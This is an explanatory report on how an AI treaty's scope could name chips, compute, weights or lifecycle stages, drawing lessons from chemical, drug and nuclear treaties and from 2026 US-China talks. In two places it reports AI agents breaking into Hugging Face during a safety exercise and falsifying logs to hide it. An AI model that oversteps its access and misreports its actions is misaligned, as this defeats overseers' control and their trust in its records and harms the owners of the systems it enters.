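# The Scope of an AI Treaty: Which Inputs, Models or Products to Name and Control

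## What the scope of an AI treaty is and what could be named in it

The scope of a treaty is the set of objects, activities, actors and purposes to which its obligations apply. A fishing treaty might cover tuna but not cod, or only boats above a certain length, and boats it does not cover can fish as before. Drafters of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) have many more options, because a chatbot is the product of a long industrial process, and a treaty could name the machines, companies or paperwork involved at any stage.

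No treaty in force limits the development of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Several groups have proposed one, and among the more detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the US and China that would halt work towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The coalition would limit training runs to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, track chips and ban some research. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

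### From chip factory to product

The process begins with chip-making equipment. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, and the Dutch company ASML has long been the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns. A treaty could name these machines, their spare parts and servicing, or the factories that house them. The factories make AI chips, which do many multiplications at once. Each chip has a model name, a speed, a price and a first buyer, and a rule can be based on any of these. Export law already works this way. The most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under a US licence is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

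Frontier work takes thousands of chips wired together in a data centre, so a treaty could name the building, the number of chips it holds, its electricity supply or the hours of chip time that its operator sells. A rule that names only the sale of chips would not cover customers abroad who rent them over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department addressed this gap with an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

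Two other ingredients, data and methods, have no physical form. Data is the text, code, images and recordings from which a model learns. Methods are the algorithms, which comprise the network's design, the procedure for training it and the techniques that get more out of each operation. A treaty could name a kind of dataset, a field of research or the publication of results, but inspectors would have to monitor people and ideas instead of machines. Scher and colleagues still include research restrictions, which they would check partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They do so because better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can get from a given amount of computation, which weakens any limit on computation alone.

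Once the chips, data and methods are in place, the developer starts the first large training run. At this point the model is a huge set of random numbers, called weights. Software feeds in a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words, for weeks or months. The size of the run is measured by its total number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A treaty could name the run by that total and require a permit before it starts, when the trained model does not yet exist.

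After this first run, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers correct this with post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Post-training can happen many times and in different places, and anyone who has the weights can do more. A treaty could name particular post-training methods, or add the computation they use to the count for the first run.

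Training produces a file of weights, which number from hundreds of billions to trillions in today's models. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can tell with certainty from the weights how the model will act in a new situation. But anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model, and making a copy costs almost nothing. A treaty could name possession of the file, its transfer to another country, or the duty to guard it against theft.

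Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and the developer's own staff do it first. They test the model, have it write code and use it to help develop the next model, sometimes well before any customer sees it. Harm can start at this stage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A treaty that named only products on the market would not have covered that episode. To cover it, drafters would have to name internal use, or tests in which agents can access the internet.

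When releasing a model, the developer can keep the weights and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model for anyone to download. A treaty could require tests before either kind of release. It could also forbid publishing the weights, which no developer can undo. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The last stage is the products themselves, such as a customer-service bot, a tumour detector or a program that picks out targets for drones. Here a treaty could name a use, an industry or a result, such as the loss of human control.

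Near the start of the process, there are few sellers and the objects are large and easy to count, but they are far removed from any harm, and the same lithography machines also make chips for ordinary phones. The harm is easy to see near the end, but by then there are millions of objects, and they can be copied freely. A treaty can cover more than one stage, as the MIRI draft does.

### Taking a scope clause apart

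The wording that sets a treaty's scope has up to five parts: an object, an activity, an actor, a purpose and a set of exemptions. An invented sentence contains all five:

> No company shall train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP for commercial use, except for medical diagnosis.

(A real treaty would require each state to stop its companies from doing this, but the short form is easier to break into parts.) Changing any one part produces a quite different treaty.

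| Part | Original wording | New wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | an AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | an AI model that can find unknown flaws in software | Small models with this ability come in and large ones without it drop out. Inspectors must test models instead of counting operations. |
| Activity | train | release | A company may train the model and use it in its own laboratory. |
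| Actor | company | person or public body | Armies, intelligence services, universities and individuals come in. |
| Purpose | for commercial use | (deleted) | Models for research or for the company's own use come in. |
| Exemption | medical diagnosis | national security | Hospitals' suppliers lose their permission and defence contractors gain one. |

The original sentence has two loopholes that are hard to see until someone tries to use them. First, it covers only "commercial" training, so a laboratory that trains a model purely to speed up its own research is exempt, at least until lawyers have argued over whether research that leads to a later product counts. Second, the sentence restricts only training, but a general-purpose model that reads scans well will also write code, since the same weights do both. Once the exempt training run is over, the company can use the weights for anything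 without breaking the rule. An exemption for a purpose therefore needs a second clause that restricts use. Treaty lawyers could call each of these loopholes a scope gap, meaning a dangerous activity that the wording does not cover.

### Schedules, lifecycles and thresholds

A schedule is an annex to a treaty that lists the controlled items, often in tiers with different duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals this way. A schedule for AI might put lithography machines in one tier and large groups of chips in another. An official can check whether an item is on the list, but a new item is not covered until the parties add it.

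A lifecycle scope covers all stages of a technology, from design through use to retirement, without listing specific items. The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes this approach. Such a scope can cover a new technique as soon as it appears, even if nobody had thought of it when the treaty was signed, but it gives inspectors less to count.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty or prohibition applies. Computation is the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and by the running time. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. A threshold can be an entry in a schedule, or a lifecycle treaty can use one to set the point at which stricter duties begin, so the two designs can overlap.

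### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The US government opposes central international control of AI, which any treaty with inspectors would probably involve to some degree. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected it at the UN Security Council in September, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned there of the dangers of their own technology, The Indian Express reports. President Trump repeated the point in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI.

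At home the administration has preferred a voluntary pledge. At the end of September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to verify that monitoring, outside auditors, and independent oversight at board level. A former US government negotiator of binding security agreements criticized the wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly about standards. In the terms used above, the accord names clear actors, the six companies, but places almost no obligation on them. Even a strict obligation would not cover any other company.

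Twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The countries included Germany, South Africa, Canada, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but the United States, China and India did not sign. The Indian Express column that describes the call also recommends a layered design, with capability thresholds that trigger tests before release, compulsory reporting of incidents across borders, and, for the most capable systems alone, inspections based on computing power and modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The columnist thinks the twenty-country proposal comes close to this design. Because "human control" is an outcome, a treaty that required it would still have to specify which systems people must control, and at which stage of the process.

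The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a further exchange, which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agenda was methods for testing advanced models before release, human judgment in command, and the incident-reporting channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nothing on that agenda would limit chips, training runs or weights.

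Even the alert channel raises a question of scope, because somebody has to define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that enters a foreign server without authorisation but does no harm would count under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

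The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and left such questions open. Trump told NBC that both of them favoured at least minimal limits on superintelligence. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). A day later he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details of their content, timing or application (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*).

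Bessent was more specific about the armed forces, but he described two different scopes. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first would cover even a routine order for spare parts, while the second could leave a small strike to a machine. It is also unclear whether taking part means that a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a much narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA reports that the new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying only that the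 two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams had been discussing the agenda, topics and participants. Because the report was published before that date, it cannot confirm that the round took place or dealt with scope. Chan told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

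## Scope by schedule: treaties that list what they control

No AI treaty has a schedule yet, so evidence on how lists work has to come from treaties on other subjects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states, contains one of the most detailed lists in arms control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends out the inspectors and publishes the treaty text. In OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the general obligations fit on one page, while the annex on inspection takes up about a hundred.

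### Three schedules and everything else

Many poisons are also industrial raw materials. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and chemical companies now use it to make plastics and pesticides. A total ban would shut their plants, but without any rule a government could stockpile phosgene and claim it was for industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, based on how dangerous they are as weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them.

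OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use that either have been developed or used as weapons by states or pose a high risk for another reason. For example, a chemical may be close in structure to one already in the schedule, or be the last ingredient before the finished agent. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, often as ingredients, and that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have served as weapons or could help to make them, but that industry may produce in bulk. Governments only have to take these criteria "into account" when they decide whether to list a chemical.

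| Tier | Examples | Sites that a state must declare | Sites open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | All producers, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (a hallucinogen), thiodiglycol (an ink solvent and mustard gas ingredient) | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
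| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol, aspirin | Above 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

The rules for Schedule 1 come close to a ban. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection (such as testing gas masks), and never more than one tonne in total. It must normally make them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the production line must not be set up to run continuously, so the facility could not quickly start supplying an army. Each year, one other site may make up to 10 kilograms for protective purposes, and others may make up to 10 kilograms each for research or medicine.

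Parties may export Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties, which may not pass them on, and both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. The parties later relaxed the notice rule for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in diagnostic tests. Governments may now give notice of medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams on the day of transfer.

Schedule 2 does not limit quantities. Companies report how much they produce, process or consume, and inspectors may visit the larger sites up to twice a year, with 48 hours' notice and for up to 96 hours per visit. Parties may not trade these chemicals with states outside the treaty. Under Schedule 3, inspectors must give five days' notice and can stay for only 24 hours, and companies may sell to buyers in those states if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use. Only production counts towards Schedule 3's 30 tonnes, so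 a factory that buys phosgene and uses it up does not have to file a Schedule 3 declaration.

The convention also covers plants that make nothing on its list. Its category of "discrete organic chemicals" includes nearly all carbon compounds, and a government must declare any site that synthesises enough of them, even if every one is harmless (sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt). The threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because many nerve and blister agents contain these elements. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) says such plants are of interest because of their "versatile production capabilities", since a plant that makes a pesticide one month might be able to make a weapon the next. The US government told its companies in the Federal Register (1999) to expect inspections of these plants from 29 April 2000,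 three years after the convention took effect.

Inspectors visit few of these plants. Each year, a country has to accept at most three inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted plants combined, plus a number equal to 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 declared sites will therefore have no more than eight inspections a year. With 1,000 sites the limit is 20, or one visit per site every fifty years on average. Even at a plant for unlisted chemicals, inspectors still work from the list, because they aim in particular to confirm that the plant holds no Schedule 1 chemicals.

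The schedules also list whole families of chemicals as well as individual ones. One entry in Schedule 1 covers the family that includes the nerve agents sarin and soman. It fixes the core of the molecule and lets two parts vary. The first can be any of four small carbon groups, and the second can be any carbon group of up to ten atoms. The second part has 879 possible forms without rings, if mirror images count as one. Combined with the four options for the first, that makes about 3,500 molecules. The entry covers all of them, though probably nobody has ever made most of them. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) annotates the schedules for readers who are not chemists and includes a section on how to read molecular structures.

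### The general-purpose criterion

The schedules determine what companies report and where inspectors go, but the prohibition is much wider. Article II of the convention defines any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must also fit those purposes. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, meaning a rule that prohibits everything of a kind, listed or not, except for permitted purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses (such as industry, farming and medicine), protection against chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement.

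Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules, and waterworks worldwide store it. After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, people repeatedly asked whether it could be a chemical weapon. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, it is one if someone releases it in war, terrorism or any other deliberate attempt to harm. The analysis explains that the convention includes this test of intended use partly to cover poisons that chemists have yet to develop.

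The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors something they can check, since they cannot observe intentions. A month's supply of chlorine has an obvious explanation at a waterworks but not in artillery shells.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer with a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret and which no schedule then named. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion still made it a chemical weapon, so any state that held it for use as one already had to declare and destroy it. But inspectors on routine visits take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, so they had little reason to look for this one until the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory,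 whatever chemicals are there, but no government did so in the treaty's first quarter-century.

A rule based on purpose can also have gaps, because somebody has to interpret the permitted purposes. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding about 800 people, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia considered this law enforcement. It took the parties until December 2021 to adopt, over Russia's objection, an understanding that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. Listing the gas in a schedule would not have resolved the dispute, which was about what police may do.

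### A criterion without a list

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on the criterion alone. It bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no preventive, protective or other peaceful justification. A newly engineered pathogen falls under the ban without any vote. But the convention has no schedule of what laboratories must report, and no inspectorate to check them. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and signed it. The ban covered all of its biological weapons work, but hardly impeded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people for most of the next two decades.

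From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, and one of their disputes was about lists. Russia wanted agreed definitions, a list of agents and threshold quantities. It had a reasonable case, because an inspector will struggle to prove a violation if nobody has decided how much anthrax a vaccine laboratory may keep. Many other delegations thought such a list would weaken the ban. If the list defined what the convention prohibited, states could claim that unlisted agents were legal, and a threshold would look like permission to keep anything below it. Thresholds also make less sense in biology than in chemistry, because bacteria multiply and a laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial.

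The draft protocol eventually included a list to help decide which facilities had to file declarations, much as the chemical schedules do. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, and the talks collapsed.

The chemical treaty suggests that this compromise over lists was workable. Its annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and governments had no difficulty treating the Salisbury poison as a weapon although it was on no list. But the delegations that feared lists had reason to worry that they would narrow attention. Companies file forms about listed items and inspectors test for them, so an unlisted weapon can be illegal and still go unnoticed.

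### Drug treaties, where the list is the scope

The UN drug conventions list the substances they control and have no general ban covering unlisted ones. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 defines a "drug" as a substance in Schedule I or II. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives among others, likewise defines its scope by its four schedules. Both treaties are meant to limit these substances to medical and scientific use, but this purpose test applies only to listed substances.

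A chemist can therefore change a few atoms in a listed molecule and may get a substance that has much the same effect but is controlled by neither treaty. UN officials call such drugs new psychoactive substances. On 6 August 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) said that 155 countries and territories had so far reported 1,525 of them, up from its count of 1,396 ten months earlier (UNODC, 2025).

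These are running totals, which can only rise. They include substances that have since disappeared, because the average new drug lasts less than two years on a national market, and some that governments have since brought under control. The number on the market in a single year is smaller. It was 755 in 2024, of which 118 were new, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026). UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) shows that the number of new arrivals fell to its lowest in a decade in 2022. It has risen since.

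Even so, the lists grow far more slowly than the market. At its annual session in March 2026, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs put three new substances under international control, two of them synthetic opioids called nitazenes. In the 2025/26 reporting period, countries reported 110 substances for the first time. Most of the 110 may never matter, so the commission doesn't need to list them all, but it must identify early which ones will last. If it takes two years to be sure about a drug, dealers may already have stopped selling it.

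Some governments instead list whole families, using a generic definition that describes a core structure and its possible variations, as the sarin entry does. China brought nitazenes under control this way in July 2025. UNODC (2026) reported that detections of a different group of opioids, the orphines, then increased. The most common orphine, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl and belongs to neither the fentanyl nor the nitazene family. Ordinary test strips probably miss it. By May 2026, ten countries had reported it, and laboratories had found it in 78 fatal overdoses, most of which also involved other drugs.

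China's family listing cannot fully explain why dealers moved from nitazenes to orphines, because cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, mainly in North America. Dealers may also have been switching from one orphine to another. Brorphine, an earlier orphine, came under international control in 2022. Cychlorphine appeared after laboratories had detected brorphine and other orphines. UNODC calls this sequence "consistent with adaptive substitution", but it does not prove that the 2022 control led to cychlorphine's appearance. The UK's drug advisers now recommend controlling orphines through both a generic definition and individual listings, as UK law already does for nitazenes.

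Listing drugs by chemical family makes substitutes harder to find, because a small change to a molecule no longer takes it off the list. But a chemist can still move to another family. A definition broad enough to prevent that, covering everything that acts on the opioid receptor, would also cover many ordinary medicines and research compounds.

Britain has also tried something close to a general-purpose criterion. Since 2016 it has banned the supply of almost any psychoactive substance for human consumption, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. This closed the legal gap, and high-street shops largely stopped selling the new drugs, but street dealers took over much of the trade and the police still had to find them.

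### What an item needs for listing to work

The chemical schedules have held up better than the drug schedules, partly because the general ban backs them up. The listed items also differ, and comparing them yields four conditions an item should meet.

**Inspectors can identify it.** A nerve agent has a definite structure, so two laboratories in rival countries that analyse the same sample should find the same molecule. If they disagree, a third laboratory can repeat the test. The test also has to work where it is needed. A well-equipped laboratory can recognise cychlorphine, but a police officer with a test strip probably cannot, so a law that names it will be hard to enforce on the street.

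**Inspectors can measure the listed item, and the amount reflects the danger.** Sarin is a laboratory sample at ten grams and an arsenal at ten tonnes, so a one-tonne ceiling or a 100-litre limit on vessels makes sense. Nuclear inspectors can also account for uranium and plutonium by weight. With bacteria, the amount in the freezer is a poor guide to how much a laboratory could have next month. Police can weigh drugs easily, but a kilogram of a strong nitazene contains many more doses than a kilogram of heroin, so a threshold that suits heroin would be much too loose for the nitazene.

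**It is necessary for the danger.** Whether an item is necessary depends on which danger the drafters have in mind. Anyone who wants to make sarin needs ingredients with a particular bond between phosphorus and carbon, and Schedule 2 covers a broad family of these. Controlling them hinders every sarin producer, and they are close to indispensable for a military stockpile of nerve agent. But the controls do nothing about an attacker who is content with a crude chlorine attack on one neighbourhood.

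**It is hard to replace.** An item can be necessary for every method known today and lose its importance once a list gives people a reason to look for another method. Opioids are easy to replace because many molecules act on the same receptor, and dealers can test new ones on their customers. A state needs years of secret work to develop a new nerve agent, since it has to survive storage and the army's own soldiers have to be able to handle it. The Soviet Union still managed it with the Novichok agents. An item is therefore hard to replace if finding a substitute takes longer than adding that substitute to the list. Substitutes for synthetic opioids are often found faster than they can be listed.

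## Scope by lifecycle: treaties that cover every stage

When substitutes appear faster than officials can list them, drafters can use a lifecycle scope, which covers every stage of a technology instead of naming items. Like the general-purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, it needs no update when somebody invents something new. But the criterion bans things according to their purpose, whereas a lifecycle scope attaches duties to activities regardless of purpose.

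Drafters of a lifecycle treaty have to decide what counts as the technology, where its life begins and where it ends. A treaty on cars could begin at the iron mine or the assembly line, and end when the last owner stops driving the car or when a scrapyard crushes it. The treaty would cover any activity between those two points that concerns a car.

### What diplomats mean by a lifecycle

Diplomats use the word "lifecycle" for three different things. Sometimes it is just a list of stages that describes the technology. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024) lists eleven stages and leaves out military systems. The resolution is not binding, and it mostly "encourages" governments to act. In its firmest passage, the Assembly calls on them to stop using systems that are impossible to operate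 in line with human rights law. The United States drafted that resolution. A few months later, the Assembly repeated the eleven stages in resolution 78/311, which China drafted.

A lifecycle can also mean a duty at every stage. The regulator of a nuclear power station approves the site, the building work, the start-up and, decades later, the dismantling, and the operator must provide evidence for each approval. In other treaties, the word means control of a material from its source to its disposal, whoever holds it, which is how nuclear inspectors track uranium.

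For AI, the most influential list of stages comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has its own convention on AI. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives eight example stages based on the OECD's work.

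| What happens | Eight stages based on the OECD's work | Eleven stages in UN resolution 78/265 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning and design | Pre-design, design |
| Gathering data | Data collection and processing | (none) |
| Building | Development, including model building and fine-tuning | Development |
| Checking | Testing, verification and validation | Evaluation, testing |
| Handing over | Supply | Sale, procurement |
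| Running | Deployment, operation and monitoring | Deployment, use, operation |
| Ending | Retirement | Decommissioning |

Neither list has a stage for making chips or guarding stored weights, because both describe the life of an AI system and start when somebody plans one. A treaty built on either list would not cover chip factories unless its drafters added them. The last stage, retirement, is also a problem for open-weight models. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can switch off all the copies of an open-weight model that strangers hold.

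The Council of Europe notes that the lifecycle stages need not come in order and may start again after a substantial change to the system. Developers often change frontier models through post-training, so a duty to test "before deployment" could apply again every few weeks.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (text reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition includes both spam filters and frontier models, but not simpler software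 that only follows rules written by people.

The drafters chose not to specify the stages in the treaty because they wanted to cover every activity from design to retirement, whoever carries it out, and expected the stages to change with the technology. According to the Council of Europe, this was one way to make the treaty "future proof".

The obligations are much weaker than this breadth suggests. Most articles require each government to "adopt or maintain measures" on a principle such as privacy, equality or accountability. "Maintain" means that a country whose existing laws meet this requirement need not pass new ones. The Council of Europe adds that the measures may include guidance and other non-binding steps, and that the convention creates no new human rights obligations. The convention also does not aim to regulate AI technologies as such, so it sets no limit on a model's size or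 abilities.

Article 16 sets the most demanding requirements. Governments must have measures for identifying and reducing risks, and these must apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle. The measures must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each government must also consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, though it decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

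When a system can significantly affect human rights, other articles require that people be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. This could matter a good deal to someone refused a loan or a welfare payment by a computer, but the convention contains little that an inspector could check at a frontier laboratory.

The duties are vague partly because the scope is so broad. A duty that has to suit a spam filter, a tumour detector and a police database, at every stage from planning to retirement, can't contain many numbers. But the EU's AI Act is also broad, and it contains quite specific duties, including some for the developers of large models. The EU has regulators and courts to enforce them, and its members had already agreed long before to make law together. The convention's negotiators had to find wording that also suited the United States, Japan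 and Israel, among others.

#### Companies

The convention's principles apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including frontier developers working for themselves or for private customers, a government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the same principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

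Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, for companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which it does not specify. If all three were bound, a firm selling software that sorts job applications would have to meet the convention's principles in Norway, but its duties in Ukraine would depend on the measures the government adopted.

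Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects "exemptions of most private sector activities" and of national security to limit the convention's effect, but thinks its flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust. "Exemption" is slightly too strong for the treatment of companies, because governments still have to address the risks. However, the convention sets no minimum for what they must do, so in some countries the result may be much the same as an exemption.

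#### Defence, security and research

The convention does not cover national defence at all. Governments can also choose not to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A government can keep a surveillance system out of the convention by calling it a security matter, and no international inspector will check that claim.

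The research exemption removes the largest part of the lifecycle. The convention does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the OECD-based list, planning, data collection, development and testing come before supply, so the exemption could cover half of the eight stages for a new system. Some of this work comes back into scope on release, when a government may have to ask, for example, whether the developer collected its data lawfully. But a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it might stay exempt for years. The text also leaves open whether a model that only the developer's own staff use has been "made available".

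The break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during a safety exercise, is a good test of the exception for risky testing. Agents that enter another company's servers may reach people's private data, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the exercise had the potential to interfere with the right to privacy and that the research exemption did not apply. However, the United States, where the agents' developer is based, has signed but not ratified the convention.

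#### Ratification

The convention is not in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, according to LexBlog. In October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, and China has not signed at all. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have signed, and if all four ratified, they and the EU could bring the convention into force without any large country.

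Signing does have some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal of what governments support. The article suggests that governments may be hesitating because a conference of the parties would start work once the convention took effect, and its interpretations could become expectations. The conference would still not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

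### Nuclear safeguards and undeclared sites

Nuclear treaties combine a broad scope with strict duties, which is easier when they cover a material that inspectors can weigh. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, known as safeguards, on all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the government declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then check the declared sites with measurements and surveillance, and compare the layout of the buildings with the plans.

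The accounts resemble those of a warehouse. The stock at the start of a period, plus deliveries and minus shipments, should equal the stock at the end. If more is missing than measurement errors can explain, the state has to account for it. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, full accounting starts after mining, when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel. Accounting ends when the material is used up or so diluted that nobody could practically recover it.

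Iraq had one of these agreements. About twice a year, inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all the reactor fuel still there. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The extent of the programme emerged only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

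In June 1991 an inspection team photographed trucks driving away with large pieces of equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The equipment used giant magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later published the details because the method seemed obsolete. Western governments had worried mainly about centrifuges.

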